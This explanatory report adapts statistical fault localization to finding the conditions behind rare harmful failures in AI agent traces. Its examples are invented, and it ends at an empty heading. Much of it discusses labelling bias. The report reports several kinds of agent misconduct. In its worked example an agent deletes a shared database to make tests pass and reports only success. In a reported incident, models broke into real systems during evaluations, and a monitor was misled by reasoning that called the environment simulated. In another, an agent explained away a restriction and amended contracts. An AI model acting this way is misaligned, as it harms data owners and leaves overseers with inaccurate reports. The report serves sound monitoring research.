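# Finding the conditions behind rare AI agent failures in large collections of traces

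## The problem and the debugging method it borrows

Statistical fault localization is a family of debugging methods that compare failing runs of a program with passing runs and rank the conditions associated with failure. Software researchers developed it in the early 2000s to find the causes of crashes in ordinary programs. Since 2025 a few groups have tried it on AI agents. An agent is a program in which a large language model chooses an action, such as running a command or opening a web page. A software tool carries out the action and returns the result to the model, which then chooses again. This loop can repeat dozens or hundreds of times with nobody watching. Occasionally an agent does something harmful that nobody wanted, and its developer wants to know what the runs where this happens have in common.

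### Traces, runs and failures

A *run* is one execution of an agent on one task. It produces one *trace* (or trajectory), the full record of the instructions, settings, messages, reasoning, tool calls and tool results. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury, 2026) lists four kinds of information in each step of a trace: the agent's reasoning, its response or proposed action, the action it took, and what the environment returned. The paper adds that many agent failures are visible only in the trace. The following trace of a coding agent, invented and much shortened, contains such a failure.

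| Step | What the trace holds | Kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The user wants the failing tests in a project to pass. Automatic approval is on, so commands run without a human's consent. | Instructions and settings |
| 1 | The agent runs the tests. Three of 41 fail because a database table has an unexpected column. | Tool call and result |
| 2 | The agent concludes that the database is a leftover from an older version. | Reasoning |
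| 3 | The agent opens a configuration file and finds the database's address and password. | Tool call and result |
| 4 | The agent deletes the database and creates an empty one. | Tool call and result |
| 5 | The agent runs the tests again. All 41 pass. | Tool call and result |
| 6 | The agent reports that the tests now pass. | Message |

The database was one that colleagues shared, not a leftover, and their records were lost with it. Someone who saw only the request and the final message would find nothing wrong, because the user asked for passing tests and got them.

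A *failure* is a run that contains the harmful action under study. Here that action is deleting data nobody asked the agent to delete, so this run is a failure even though the agent finished its task. Every other run counts as a success, even if the agent gave up and left the tests broken. These definitions focus the analysis on the harm rather than the agent's general competence.

A *predicate* is a yes-or-no statement about a run. For example, "Automatic approval was on" is true of this run, and "The agent looked at the database's contents before deleting it" is false. The second predicate makes sense only for runs in which the agent got as far as deleting a database. A predicate's *observation point* is the place in a run where one can check it. The predicate counts as observed if the run reached that place, and as true if the statement also held. Every run has an approval setting to check,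 but very few reach the deletion of a database. The *spectrum* is a table with a row for each run, a column for each predicate, and a column for the run's outcome. Counts from this table are used to rank the predicates.

The *base rate* is the share of all runs that are failures. Suppose a developer has 1,000,000 runs of the coding agent, of which 250 are failures. This collection, also invented, is the worked example throughout the report. Its base rate is 0.025%, or one failure in 4,000 runs. At that rate, reading traces at random is close to useless, because someone who read 1,000 of them would have about a 78% chance of finding no failures.

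### Three questions about a failure

A developer can ask whether a particular run failed, which step of a failed run went wrong, or which conditions make runs fail. People often lump these questions together as "diagnosis." Statistical fault localization is most useful for the last question, and it can only be used once the developer knows which runs failed.

A separate body of research tries to find the step that went wrong in a single trace. In *AGENTRX* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), annotators marked the first error from which the agent never recovered in each of 170 failed traces. An automatic system found the marked step in 42.7% of traces from a retail benchmark and 82.5% of traces from a cloud-incident tool whose runs are typically three steps long. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that a newer system averaged 34.11% over seven test sets and scored 24.41% on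 coding traces of about 120 steps.

Even perfect accuracy at finding the failing step would not show which conditions lead to failure. The annotators for Barke and colleagues spent 20 to 24 minutes on each trace, so a team could work through all 250 failures in the invented collection in roughly 80 to 100 hours. The result would be 250 marked steps, presumably deletion commands or the reasoning just before them. A permission setting might never appear among them because it is not a step. Even if the team noticed that automatic approval was on in most of the 250 failures, it would need to check how often the setting was on in the 999,750 successes before drawing a conclusion.

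### The origin in software debugging

By 2003, Microsoft, Netscape and the desktop projects GNOME and KDE were already collecting crash reports over the internet. *Bug Isolation via Remote Program Sampling* (Liblit, Aiken and colleagues, 2003) pointed out that these reports described the program's state after a crash but not what had led up to it. It also noted that the reports came only from runs that crashed, so engineers had trouble telling behaviour that caused crashes from behaviour common to all runs.

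Their remedy was to insert small checks into a program before users received it, and to have every copy send its results to a central database whether or not it crashed. Running every check would have slowed the program down, so each one ran at random, for example one time in a hundred. The choice had to be random because a fixed count can miss some checks entirely. If a loop contains two checks and the program performs exactly every hundredth check it meets, it performs one of the two on every fiftieth pass and never performs the other. Making a separate random choice at every check is fair but slow, so the program drew a random number in advance for how many checks to skip, and ran a copy of its code without checks until the next check it had to perform was near.

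Each report listed how many times the program had found each predicate true. Liblit and colleagues discarded the order of events to keep the reports small. A single report is very incomplete, so the method needs a great many of them. Zheng, Jordan and colleagues (2003), in *Statistical Debugging of Sampled Programs*, analyzed samples from thousands of user runs to find the features most correlated with crashes.

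For the public release that followed, Liblit, Naik and colleagues (2004) prepared modified versions of several large open-source programs, hoping to reach hundreds or thousands of users (*Public Deployment of Cooperative Bug Isolation*). The Cooperative Bug Isolation Project told volunteers that they helped every time they used the software, whether or not it crashed. A user on a mailing list asked whether the programs sent bug reports automatically after a crash. Liblit (2006) replied in *Cooperative Bug Isolation for Fedora Core 5* that they sent reports after every run, but only for users who had agreed to take part. He acknowledged that this was a bit unusual and explained that the analysis needs both good and bad runs because it looks for differences between them.

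*Scalable Statistical Bug Isolation*, a 2005 paper by Liblit, Naik and colleagues, distinguishes between observed and true predicates. When a program checks a function's return value and finds it negative, it observes six predicates at once: less than zero, at most zero, greater than zero, at least zero, equal to zero and not equal to zero. Three of them are true. The report used in the analysis has one bit for the outcome of the run and one bit for each predicate.

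One of their cases shows what this adds to a crash report. An image-processing program called EXIF sometimes crashed while saving a file, and the crash report listed only functions involved in saving. A strong predictor of those crashes was that a check in a function that loads files had found that some data would overrun the space set aside for it. When that happened, the loading function returned early and left a piece of memory unset. The program crashed much later, when the saving function tried to copy that memory. Liblit and colleagues found three previously unknown bugs in EXIF and needed less than twenty minutes to track down and verify the cause of each. The deleted database is a fairly close parallel, since the condition that explains the deletion may also have occurred many steps earlier.

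In the 2005 paper's case studies, however, the researchers ran each of five programs on about 32,000 random inputs instead of using reports from the public. The results show that the statistics work on sampled data from controlled tests, but they are weaker evidence about the messier mix of real users' tasks.

### What carries over to agents

The method needs many runs, a pass/fail label for each, and recorded events to build predicates from. Little of it depends on crashes or on the programming language C, and agent developers have plenty of runs and recorded events. Liblit and colleagues stressed that any way of labelling runs would do. One bug they planted in a plagiarism detector made its output wrong but never crashed it, so they labelled runs by comparing the output with that of a correct version. They also suggested looking for predictors of any program event, such as writing to disk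 or sending a message over the network, and an agent deleting a database is also such an event.

In one respect, agents are easier to study than conventional software. The 2005 paper describes complete traces as ideal but impractical, because no user would tolerate the slowdown from recording them. Agent traces are close to that ideal, and they keep the order of events, which the early bug reports could not include.

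Other parts of the method transfer less well. Runs of a C program are comparable because a given line is the same place in every run. An agent has fixed code around it, but the decisions of interest come from a language model reading text. Ge, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Trajectory-Guided Fault Localization for Agent Skill Evolution*, met this difficulty with agent skills, which are packages of written guidance that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. They scored the agent's actions instead of scoring each instruction like a line of code, because the agent loads a skill document whole and the trace doesn't show which instructions it followed.

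The records are also largely free text. In *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025) give the example of a web search whose description differs in punctuation and word order between runs. They had a language model split up the logs and group descriptions with the same meaning before they counted anything. A bad grouping changes the counts, and the error can't be detected from the calculations that follow.

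Chance also plays a larger role in agent failures than in failures of traditional software. Huo and colleagues overstate the difference a little when they describe traditional software as giving the same output for the same input. A C program that writes past the end of a buffer may or may not crash, depending on how the system has laid out memory, and the 2005 method estimates probabilities of failure for this reason. With agents, the model's choice of action is itself partly random. Two runs can match on every recorded condition up to step 3 of the example trace and then diverge, with one agent deleting the database and the other asking the user first. A predicate can therefore describe the dangerous situation correctly and still be true in far more successes than failures.

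Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026), in *Agent System Operations*, argue that differences like these limit how far existing techniques for running and maintaining software apply to agents. Their example is log-based anomaly detection, which looks for abnormal patterns in system logs and misses failures specific to agents. This objection applies less to comparing labelled runs, because the comparison can use a failure that looks ordinary in the log if somebody has labelled it correctly.

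### How far researchers have applied it to agents

The published agent studies are small, and most of the failures in them are common. Ge and colleagues (2025) describe their system, FAMAS, as the first to apply this kind of analysis to multi-agent systems, in which several agents work on one task. FAMAS starts from a failed run, repeats the task 20 times, and ranks the actions in the original run by how they recur across the repeats. In 29.35% of 184 failed runs, the top-ranked action was the one human experts had marked. The best result from having the language model GPT-4o read the log without the task's correct answer was 13.54%.

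That lead has not lasted, as newer models have become better at reading single traces. Qi and colleagues simply asked Claude Opus 4.6, a 2026 model, to find the critical step, and their reported results work out to about 41% on the same 184 logs, though the two studies match answers in slightly different ways. FAMAS compares runs to find a step in one failure, and does not look for conditions shared by failures on different tasks.

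SkillMorph, the 2026 system from Ge and colleagues, does pool tasks. On its main benchmark, it runs five tasks three times each, scores the actions across those 15 runs, and passes the most suspicious actions to a language model that revises the skill. After three rounds, 92.24% of trials on unseen tasks succeeded, compared with 75.44% with the original skills. The gain comes from the ranking and the rewriting together. About a quarter of trials failed with the original skills, so 15 runs would usually include three or four failures, whereas 15 runs from the invented collection would almost certainly include none.

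The least encouraging evidence comes from *Insights Generator* (Manglik, Kalmath and colleagues, 2026). In this system, language-model agents propose hypotheses from a sample of traces and then test each one on the whole collection, which works out at about 250 traces in one illustrative finding. The paper compares the system with four statistical baselines, including fault localization on elements of the traces, and uses a language model to write up the baselines' output. A model judged the resulting reports against those of the Insights Generator, and the statistical reports won none of 48 rounds. The judge compared only the written reports and had no known answer to check them against, so the result is weak evidence about whether the top-ranked conditions did predict failure. But a developer also has to understand the output, and a ranked list of conditions evidently does not explain failures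 well.

Two other papers resemble the method in different ways. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (2026) codes traces for features of the agent's behaviour and fits a linear model whose coefficients show which features are associated with failure and which with success. *Wink* (2026) works at production scale with classifiers calibrated on human-annotated samples, but its stated use for them is to measure how often coding agents misbehave and how that changes over time.

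As of December 2026, no published study appears to score predicates over millions of agent traces. Using the method on a collection like the invented one means extrapolating from software experiments with tens of thousands of runs and from agent studies that compare 15 to a few hundred traces at a time.

Counting is unlikely to be the obstacle. FAMAS needed about 105 minutes per failure on average, but the statistics typically took less than a minute. The rest went to rerunning the task and turning logs into comparable actions. Reading a million traces by machine is expensive but possible. Barke and colleagues put the cost of a plain model judge at $0.05 a trace, or $50,000 for one pass over the collection. It is less clear whether a language model would apply the same predicate consistently across a million traces. With only 250 failures to explain, even a low error rate among the successes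 could produce more mislabeled traces than there are failures.

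## Deciding which runs failed

Every later step uses the outcome column of the spectrum, so errors in that column can change the score of any predicate. Early debugging researchers could mostly rely on crashes to identify failed runs, but an agent that deletes a database rarely crashes, so a *labeller* has to judge from the trace whether the agent did harm. The labeller can be a person, a program or a language model. In a collection of a million traces, a language model labels most of them.

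### Searching in two stages

Having a strong model read every trace is expensive, so developers often search in two stages. A cheap filter checks every trace and keeps those with some sign of trouble. A model or a person then reads the traces it kept.

*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a search of 141,006 runs for evidence that Claude had reached the internet from tests that should have been sealed off. Anthropic, which develops Claude, began the search in July 2026, after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had broken out of a test environment. The company found three incidents, spread over six runs, in which a model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The models had been set exercises in which they had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. According to the prompt, they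 had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it open.

That scan missed a case. Anthropic explained in September that it had wanted to disclose the incidents quickly and had relied on an agentic search, which missed a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR, an outside evaluation organisation. It contained a fourth incident, from January 2026, which no review of the other transcripts could have found.

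Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, including many from training and from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The filter flagged 9.2 million of them (1.9%) for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, and Claude reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents, seven runs in all, and nothing else of similar or worse severity. At the $0.05 a trace that Barke and colleagues reported for a plain model judge, reading all the transcripts would cost about $24 million, and reading only the flagged ones about $460,000.

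The filter looked for something the harm required, which is easier to match by machine than the harm itself. The search found all four known incidents again, which is a useful but limited check because the same partner built the evaluations they came from, and a different kind of incident might leave different signs.

A two-stage search catches a failure only if the filter keeps it and the reviewer recognises it. If the filter keeps 95% of failures and the reviewer recognises 95% of those, the search catches about 90%. Filters tend to miss whole categories of failures. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, a 2026 guide, describes a search for runs in which an agent had refused to continue, where some clear refusals contained none of the obvious keywords. *Carried-Over and Agent-Native Threats in the Supply Chain of LLM Agent Skills* (2026) reports tests of two filters in a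 search for security flaws. The second filter kept 103 of 104 real flaws, and a random check of 50 discarded findings turned up no missed flaw. The first filter missed flaws almost entirely because it did not scan JavaScript files with two less common extensions. A filter for deletion commands in the invented collection could similarly miss failures if some agents delete data by running a script whose contents never appear in the trace.

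### What a low base rate does to precision

Suppose the whole search catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.1% of successes. In the invented collection, it flags 225 of the 250 failures and about 1,000 of the 999,750 successes. Its *precision*, the share of flagged runs that are failures, is 225 out of 1,225, or 18%. To reach 90% precision while still catching 225 failures, it could wrongly flag only 25 successes, or about one in 40,000.

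Even a false-alarm rate of 0.1% is optimistic by the standard of published labellers. Mohl, Gardner-Challis and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks*, built language-model scanners for four kinds of flaw in tests of agents and compared them with human grades. The scanner with the best overall score caught 93% of the flaws it looked for and wrongly flagged 14% of the other transcripts. That rate would produce about 140,000 false alarms in the invented collection. The lowest false-alarm rate was 2%, from a combination of scanners that caught only 15% of the flaws. Deciding whether a test is too easy to guess takes judgement, though, so a labeller for deleted databases should do better.

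False alarms spread evenly over the successes weaken a real pattern without reversing it. Suppose a predicate is true in 80% of failures and 20% of successes. Among the 1,225 flagged runs, it is true in about 180 of the failures and 200 of the false alarms, or 31% altogether, so the contrast shrinks from 80% versus 20% to 31% versus 20%. The 25 missed failures barely change the 20% figure because they are counted with almost a million successes.

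Low precision is also fairly easy to fix by reading the flagged runs. Barke and colleagues' annotators needed 20 to 24 minutes per trace. At that rate, a team could read all 1,225 flagged runs in 410 to 490 hours, and checking for one specific action should be faster.

### How uneven errors invent a cause

Labelling errors are more misleading when their rate differs between groups of runs. Suppose half the runs in the invented collection had automatic approval on, and the setting had no effect on deletions. The labeller catches 90% of failures in both groups but raises false alarms four times as often when automatic approval is on.

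| | Automatic approval on | Automatic approval off |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 500,000 | 500,000 |
| Actual failures | 125 | 125 |
| Failures flagged | about 112 | about 112 |
| False-alarm rate | 0.2% | 0.05% |
| False alarms | about 1,000 | about 250 |
| All flagged runs | about 1,112 | about 362 |

Judging by the flagged runs, automatic approval appears to triple the risk. The Increase of the predicate should be zero, but it is 0.075 percentage points, three times the base rate. An ordinary significance test would not catch this error, because the gap between the groups is about 20 times its standard error. With ten times as many runs, the ratio would still be three and would look more certain.

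Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, gives the algebra for comparing two versions of an agent, and it applies to any two groups. Call the share of failures that the labeller flags its *sensitivity*, s, and the share of successes that it flags its *false-alarm rate*, f. If the true failure rate in a group is p, then

flagged rate = f + (s − f) × p

When s and f are the same in both groups, the difference between the flagged rates is (s − f) times the true difference, so it has the right sign but is too small. When s or f differs between the groups, the comparison includes an extra term, which for rare failures is almost exactly the difference between the two false-alarm rates. In the example, that term is 0.15 percentage points, which would be negligible for a common outcome but is six times the base rate here.

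Reading every flagged run would remove these false alarms, but the labeller could still miss more failures in one group than in the other. If it caught 95% of failures with automatic approval on and 60% with it off, the confirmed failures would number about 119 and 75. Automatic approval would again wrongly look dangerous, even though every confirmed failure had been checked by hand.

Farahat (2026), in *Who Is the Regression About?*, found a bias of this kind in 35,618 job advertisements. The study used a language model to label which jobs were remote, then estimated how much more those jobs paid. The model wrongly flagged fewer than 1% of the other jobs, so it would have passed a check of its precision. But it missed 55% of the remote jobs, and the ones it missed paid about 8% more than the ones it caught. It caught remote work mentioned at the top of short advertisements but missed a single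 mention in a long one, and long advertisements were for better-paid jobs. As a result, the estimated pay gap was nearly 40% too low. Farahat's labels describe the suspected cause rather than the outcome, but in both cases the bias arises because the labelling errors are correlated with the other variable in the comparison. Agent traces vary enormously in length, so a labeller that misses one bad command in a long trace could make any predicate typical of long runs look safe.

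### Where uneven errors come from

The most direct source of bias is a labeller that can see the condition under study. A reviewer who reads "automatic approval: on" at the top of a trace may expect trouble and judge a doubtful deletion more harshly. In Farahat's study, one person's judgements about remote work varied about three times as steeply with salary when the salary was visible as when it was hidden. Farahat calls the difference suggestive but not conclusive.

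A labeller may also accept the agent's account of what it is doing. In one of the four incidents, the model Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository while its reasoning described the internet as simulated. When Anthropic later ran a monitor over that transcript, the monitor flagged about 1% of the model's actions if it could read the reasoning and about 50% if it could not. Someone who used such labels to test the predicate "the agent's reasoning calls the environment a simulation" could find that it correlates with safe behaviour, because the same reasoning persuades the labeller that the actions are safe.

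Removing the reasoning does not always help. In another incident, the monitor flagged the run only because the model had noted the harm in its reasoning, and it flagged nothing when shown the actions alone. Li tested a milder form of the problem by randomly showing or withholding the agent's final message when language models judged its code. On average, the message did not make the judges accept more failed work. How much an agent's words influence a labeller therefore seems to depend on the task and on what the agent writes.

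Models' statements can mislead human analysts too. Anthropic's July report stated that the models had believed the real systems were part of a simulation. In September, after further work that included rerunning the models from points in the transcripts, the company said it should not have made such strong claims based on the models' own statements.

Labeling errors can also depend on the kind of task. Mohl and colleagues' scanners for leaked answers wrongly flagged almost every run of a hacking benchmark, probably because the tasks involve looking for off-limits information. If those flags were used as failure labels, any predicate common in hacking tasks would look like a possible cause of failure.

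A judge's error rate can also change with the agent's version. Li had language models judge code written by 35 versions of a coding agent on 250 tasks, using tests to determine whether the code was correct. The judges accepted code that failed the tests more often when it came from a more capable agent, even after Li allowed for differences between tasks. If judges like these label the runs, those that used a newer model could appear to fail less often than they do.

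Asking a model the same question several times does little to correct its errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that, on one of its two datasets, the errors of judges built on the same Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97. A majority vote among these judges therefore mostly repeats the same mistakes.

### Checking a sample by hand

The most dependable remedy is for people to check a random sample of runs, both flagged and unflagged, and to weight each run by how likely it was to enter the sample. If people check one in five of some group of runs, each checked run stands for five. The estimated number of failures is then

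flagged runs + sum over checked runs of (true label − labeller's label) ÷ chance of selection

A failure is labelled 1 and a success 0, so a false alarm contributes a negative number and a miss a positive one. Restricting the whole calculation to runs where a predicate is true gives the failure count needed to score that predicate. Farahat uses an estimator of this type, which does not require the labeller's error rate to be the same everywhere.

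Suppose people check 200 flagged runs from each group in the two-group example. With automatic approval on, they would expect about 20 real failures and 180 false alarms. Each checked run represents 5.6 flagged runs, so the correction removes about 1,000 of the 1,112 flagged runs. With automatic approval off, they would expect 62 failures and 138 false alarms. Each checked run represents 1.8 flagged runs, so the correction removes about 250 of the 362. The corrected count is about 112 failures in both groups, with standard errors of roughly 21 and 8, so automatic approval no longer looks like a cause of failure.

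Failures are much harder to count among unflagged runs. The invented collection has 25 missed failures among 998,775 unflagged runs. A random check of 10,000 of these runs would most likely find none. That result would only show, with 95% confidence, that there were fewer than about 300 missed failures, a limit higher than the number of failures in the whole collection. If the check found one failure, the estimate would be about 100 missed failures.

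Sampling more heavily where misses are likely is more efficient. Suppose the labeller also gives each run a suspicion score, and the 10,000 unflagged runs with the highest scores contain 20 of the 25 misses. Checking a random 2,000 of those should turn up about four failures, each representing five. An inaccurate score wastes checks but doesn't make the estimate invalid. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) makes this point about grouping a model's outputs by its stated confidence, where validity comes from random sampling within each group and from the weights. The other 988,775 runs still need some checking, and most of the remaining uncertainty will come from them.

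Mohl and colleagues sampled this way, aiming for 25 flagged and 25 unflagged transcripts from each benchmark, and still struggled to collect the 100 confirmed flaws they wanted. Their graders could also see the scanners' output, which may have biased the human grades towards the scanners'.

People make mistakes in these checks too. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes human reviewers who dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives. A reviewer who has just rejected four flags out of five could easily reject a real one. Having two people check independently, using a written rule for what counts as a failure, gives some protection. Keeping the runs with rejected flags among the other successes is also important, because comparing failures with those runs alone would introduce its own bias.

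### Correcting for known error rates

If a developer already knows the labeller's sensitivity and false-alarm rate, a formula that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 recovers the true failure rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend it for language-model judges. It rearranges the earlier equation:

true rate = (flagged rate − f) ÷ (s − f)

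For the invented collection, this is (0.1225% − 0.1%) ÷ (90% − 0.1%), which gives 0.025%, or 250 failures. This answer is correct because the error rates are exact. If the developer had estimated the false-alarm rate at 0.11%, the formula would give 139 failures, and at 0.09% it would give 361.

People would have to check about 100,000 successes to estimate a false-alarm rate of 0.1% with a standard error of a tenth of its value. Lee and colleagues show how to divide the checks between true positives and true negatives to get the narrowest interval, and in one of their examples about 200 checked cases give an interval ten percentage points wide. An interval that wide is useful for a benchmark score near 30%, but it is 400 times the base rate in the invented collection. So for rare failures, checking the flagged runs directly is usually a better use of people's time.

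The formula also needs separate error rates for each group. If the developer applies the average false-alarm rate, 0.125%, to both approval settings, the corrected counts are 542 failures with automatic approval on and minus 292 with it off. The true difference is zero, but the correction increases the estimated difference from 750 to 834, because dividing by s − f enlarges any remaining imbalance.

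Lee and colleagues showed that their estimate stays unbiased when the mix of cases changes, but only if the judge's error rates depend on nothing except the true label. Two later studies found that this condition often fails. When Li corrected judgements of a new agent version using error rates from the old one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 percentage points. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) compared two models on biology questions and found that one judge's s − f was 0.18 on one model's answers and 0.53 on the other's. Using the same error rates for both models could produce a confident estimate that ranked them in the wrong order. Fiedler advises measuring s − f in each group before trusting a shared correction, although this takes much of the work that sharing was supposed to save.

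### Hiding the predicate from the labeller

Preventing uneven errors is easier than correcting them. Before the labeller reads a trace, the developer can remove the setting under study and anything that reveals it. If the setting is automatic approval, that includes messages in which the agent asks a human for consent. Farahat's procedure similarly hides the outcome from readers, but this can also remove evidence they need. Removing every sentence that mentioned pay also removed the evidence about remote work from 6 to 12% of the job advertisements.

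Some predicates overlap with the definition of failure, which here depends on whether anybody asked for the deletion. If a labeller counts a user's click on "approve" as asking for the deletion, they will find fewer failures when automatic approval is off, purely because of the definition. The developer has to decide beforehand what counts as asking, for instance by judging only whether the original request called for a deletion. A labeller can then apply the rule without seeing any approvals.

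Where it is impractical to hide the setting from the labeller, the developer can measure how much it affects the labels by having the same few thousand traces labelled twice, once with the setting shown as on and once as off. The traces whose labels change are good candidates for a human check.

### Splitting "harmful" into types

A single label for "harmful" can cover actions with little in common. In a simulated version of its incidents, Anthropic counted runs with at least one "severely harmful action," a category that included faking an identity, planting a malicious file, deceiving a person and breaking into someone else's system. Claude Mythos 5 did at least one of these in 82% of runs. This total is useful for comparing models, but the conditions that lead an agent to fake an identity may be unrelated to those that lead it to break into a system.

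Suppose that 40 of the 250 failures in the invented collection are agents running an old cleanup script, and that one project template is present in all 40 and in 5% of all other runs. If all 250 failures share one label, the template appears in about 20% of the failures with that label. If the 40 have their own label, it appears in 100% of them. Separate labels make the pattern much clearer, but each type then has fewer failures to analyse.

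The labeller also needs to be checked separately for each type of failure. Mohl and colleagues' GPT-5.4 scanners caught between 25% and 93% of flaws, depending on the kind. If the results of such scanners were combined into one label, it would mostly reflect the flaws that are easy to spot, and any conditions found with it would mostly be the conditions behind those flaws.

Some cases have no single right answer. If a user asks an agent to "clean up the project" and it deletes old results, reasonable people will disagree about whether that was a failure. The usual corrections assume that every case has one true label. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an example from political texts in which different defensible readings of the ambiguous cases could reverse the sign of a result. Mohl and colleagues graded severity from 0 to 3, with 1 for inconclusive evidence,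 and counted only grades of 2 and above as flaws. A developer who records grades like these can score the predicates twice, counting the doubtful runs first as failures and then as successes, and distrust any predicate whose rank changes.

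## Turning a trace into predicates

A trace is mostly text, but the spectrum needs yes-or-no columns. Somebody has to decide which statements to check and where in a run to check them, and scoring can't find any condition they leave out.

### How the 2005 system chose its predicates

Liblit and colleagues generated predicates automatically from the code of a C program, so nobody had to guess what might matter. At every branch, such as an "if" statement or a loop test, one predicate recorded whether the program had ever taken the true path and another whether it had ever taken the false path. At every function call that returned a number, the six predicates described earlier compared the result with zero, because C functions often signal an error by the sign of what they return. At every assignment to a variable, six predicates compared the new value with every other variable of the same type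 and six with every constant, because many bugs involve going past a boundary.

These rules produced 857,384 predicates for Rhythmbox, a music player with about 56,000 lines of code. Often 98 or 99% of a program's predicates predicted nothing. That was acceptable because each check took little computation and the useless predicates could be filtered out by score.

The usual sampling rate of one check in 100 collected too little data from code that runs rarely. If each run reaches a place in the code once, sampling records it in only 1% of runs. Two predicates that describe the same bug would then have records from almost entirely different runs and would look unrelated. Liblit and colleagues therefore used 1,000 training runs to estimate how often the program reached each place, and set the rates to collect about 100 samples of each predicate. The program performed every check at places it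 was likely to reach fewer than 100 times, and sampled at a rate of at least one in 100 everywhere else. The results were identical to those from checking everything in three of the five case studies, and had only minor differences in the other two.

Agent traces don't need this kind of sampling because they already record nearly everything. Sampling would make rare failures harder to study. If only one check in a hundred were recorded, a predicate that each run reaches once would have records from only two or three of the 250 failures in the invented collection. With agents, most of the effort goes into reading the traces afterwards.

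### Why the observation point matters

Liblit and colleagues give an example of a predicate that perfectly predicts failure but doesn't explain it. When a pointer, a variable that should hold a memory address, is empty, a program sets x to 0, then tries to use the pointer and crashes. Every run in which "x equals 0" is true at that line fails, but so does every run that reaches the line, because the pointer is already empty.

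The same thing can happen with agents. In the invented collection, suppose 20,000 runs contain a command that changes a database, including all 250 failures. In 4,000 of those runs, 50 of which failed, the agent used a password it had found in a file. Runs where this predicate is true fail 1.25% of the time, which is 50 times the base rate. But the failure rate for all 20,000 runs that change a database is also 1.25%, so within that group, runs that used a found password fail no more often than the rest.

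A predicate can also be neither true nor false in a run. *CLAWSBENCH* (Li, Choe and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on office tasks in simulated email, chat, calendar and document services, with misleading instructions planted in some of the material. In 7,224 trials, only one agent explicitly recognised such an instruction. The researchers attributed all other resistance to agents that never reached the planted text. For those runs, the correct entry for "the agent obeyed the planted instruction" is "not observed", because "false" would make the runs look like evidence of caution.

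A run can reach the same observation point many times. The 2005 analysis counted a predicate as true if it held at least once, which is a risky rule for agents because their runs vary widely in length. If a predicate holds at a random 1% of commands, it will be true at least once in about 10% of runs with 10 commands and 63% of runs with 100. Any failure that is more common in long runs would appear to be associated with that predicate. Checking the predicate at a single moment, such as the first command that changes a database, avoids most of this problem.

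### Predicates for an agent

The table shows how the coding agent's traces could supply each kind of predicate.

| Kind | Example | Observation point |
|---|---|---|
| Setting | Automatic approval was on | Start of the run |
| Setting | The tools on offer included a database client | Start of the run |
| Setting | The agent had internet access | Start of the run |
| Setting | The run used the newest model version | Start of the run |
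| Event | The command named a database outside the project folder | First command that changes a database |
| Event | The user or a rule denied the request | First request for permission |
| Event | The agent retried the same command unchanged | First failed command |
| Order | The agent made a backup beforehand | First command that changes a database |
| Timing | More than 50 steps had passed since the user's last message | First command that changes a database |
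| Meaning | The agent could not complete the task within its scope | First failed attempt at the task |

Settings are the easiest to check and can have a large effect. Li and colleagues varied the model, the written skills available to it, an extra prompt with safety rules, and the harness, which is the software that carries out the model's tool calls. With skills but no extra prompt, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite took unsafe actions in 18% of safety trials on one harness and 48% on another. They attributed the difference to the second harness's fail-open design. Someone looking only for a bad step in the trace could easily miss such a cause.

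Events usually need grouping because two commands rarely match word for word. A predicate should therefore refer to a class of arguments, such as "a web request to a service on the agent's own machine." Li and colleagues counted 1,471 requests of this kind by GPT-5.4 on one harness and 25 on another, and treated them as attempts to probe the test environment. Permission decisions are simpler because some products already log them. Anthropic's documentation describes an event that its software logs for each decision about whether a tool may run, which is a natural place to observe denials.

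Predicates about missing steps are harder because a text search can't find text that isn't there. The instructions for the Insights Generator, Manglik and colleagues' system for testing hypotheses about traces, suggest imagining what an agent would have written if it had taken the step, searching for that text, and comparing the runs that contain it with those that don't.

Some conditions are apparent only from reading the trace. In one of Li and colleagues' tasks, a legal document prohibited the agent from amending any contracts until the client had been notified. In one setup, Claude Sonnet 4.6 noticed this instruction, decided it was one of the planted overrides that its safety rules required it to ignore, and changed all five contracts. The predicate "the agent found a restriction and explained it away" would capture this, but a list of tool calls would not show it.

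### Making free text comparable

In FAMAS, Ge and colleagues split each log into chunks and use a language model to turn them into triples of agent, action and resulting state. They group the triples by agent, and the model then merges those whose actions and states mean the same thing. Each merged group becomes a column in the spectrum. The state matters because the same action can go well or badly. In their example, failed runs often contain a web search that returned the wrong results and successful runs usually contain a more effective one, but both would count as "search" without the state.

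FAMAS only has to do this for repeated runs of one task. A million traces of different tasks would produce far too many triples to compare in one prompt, and separate batches could end up with different groups. A fixed vocabulary avoids the problem. *On the Behavioral Traits of LLM Agents* (2026) has a model label each step using a taxonomy of 10 groups and 46 more specific actions, and support every label with an exact quotation from the step. The labels yield 211 features per trace.

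*How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026) applied the same taxonomy to 3,455 descriptions of agent behaviour from 211 papers, compared with the 20 papers used to build it. This tests the taxonomy's breadth but provides little evidence about whether its categories are specific enough for a particular harm. A developer studying deleted databases would probably need to add categories, such as whether the data was shared.

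Rules can replace the model where logs have a regular format. *Interaction Pattern-Based Fault Localization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Duminică, 2026) used rules to reduce every event to one of eight labels, including "plan," "act" and "failed check." Each predicate is a short sequence of labels, such as "request, plan, act, failed check," and is true of any run that contains it. The study scored these predicates on 987 traces from four multi-agent frameworks. The rules are fast and give the same answer every time, but somebody has to write a parser for each framework.

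### Having models propose predicates

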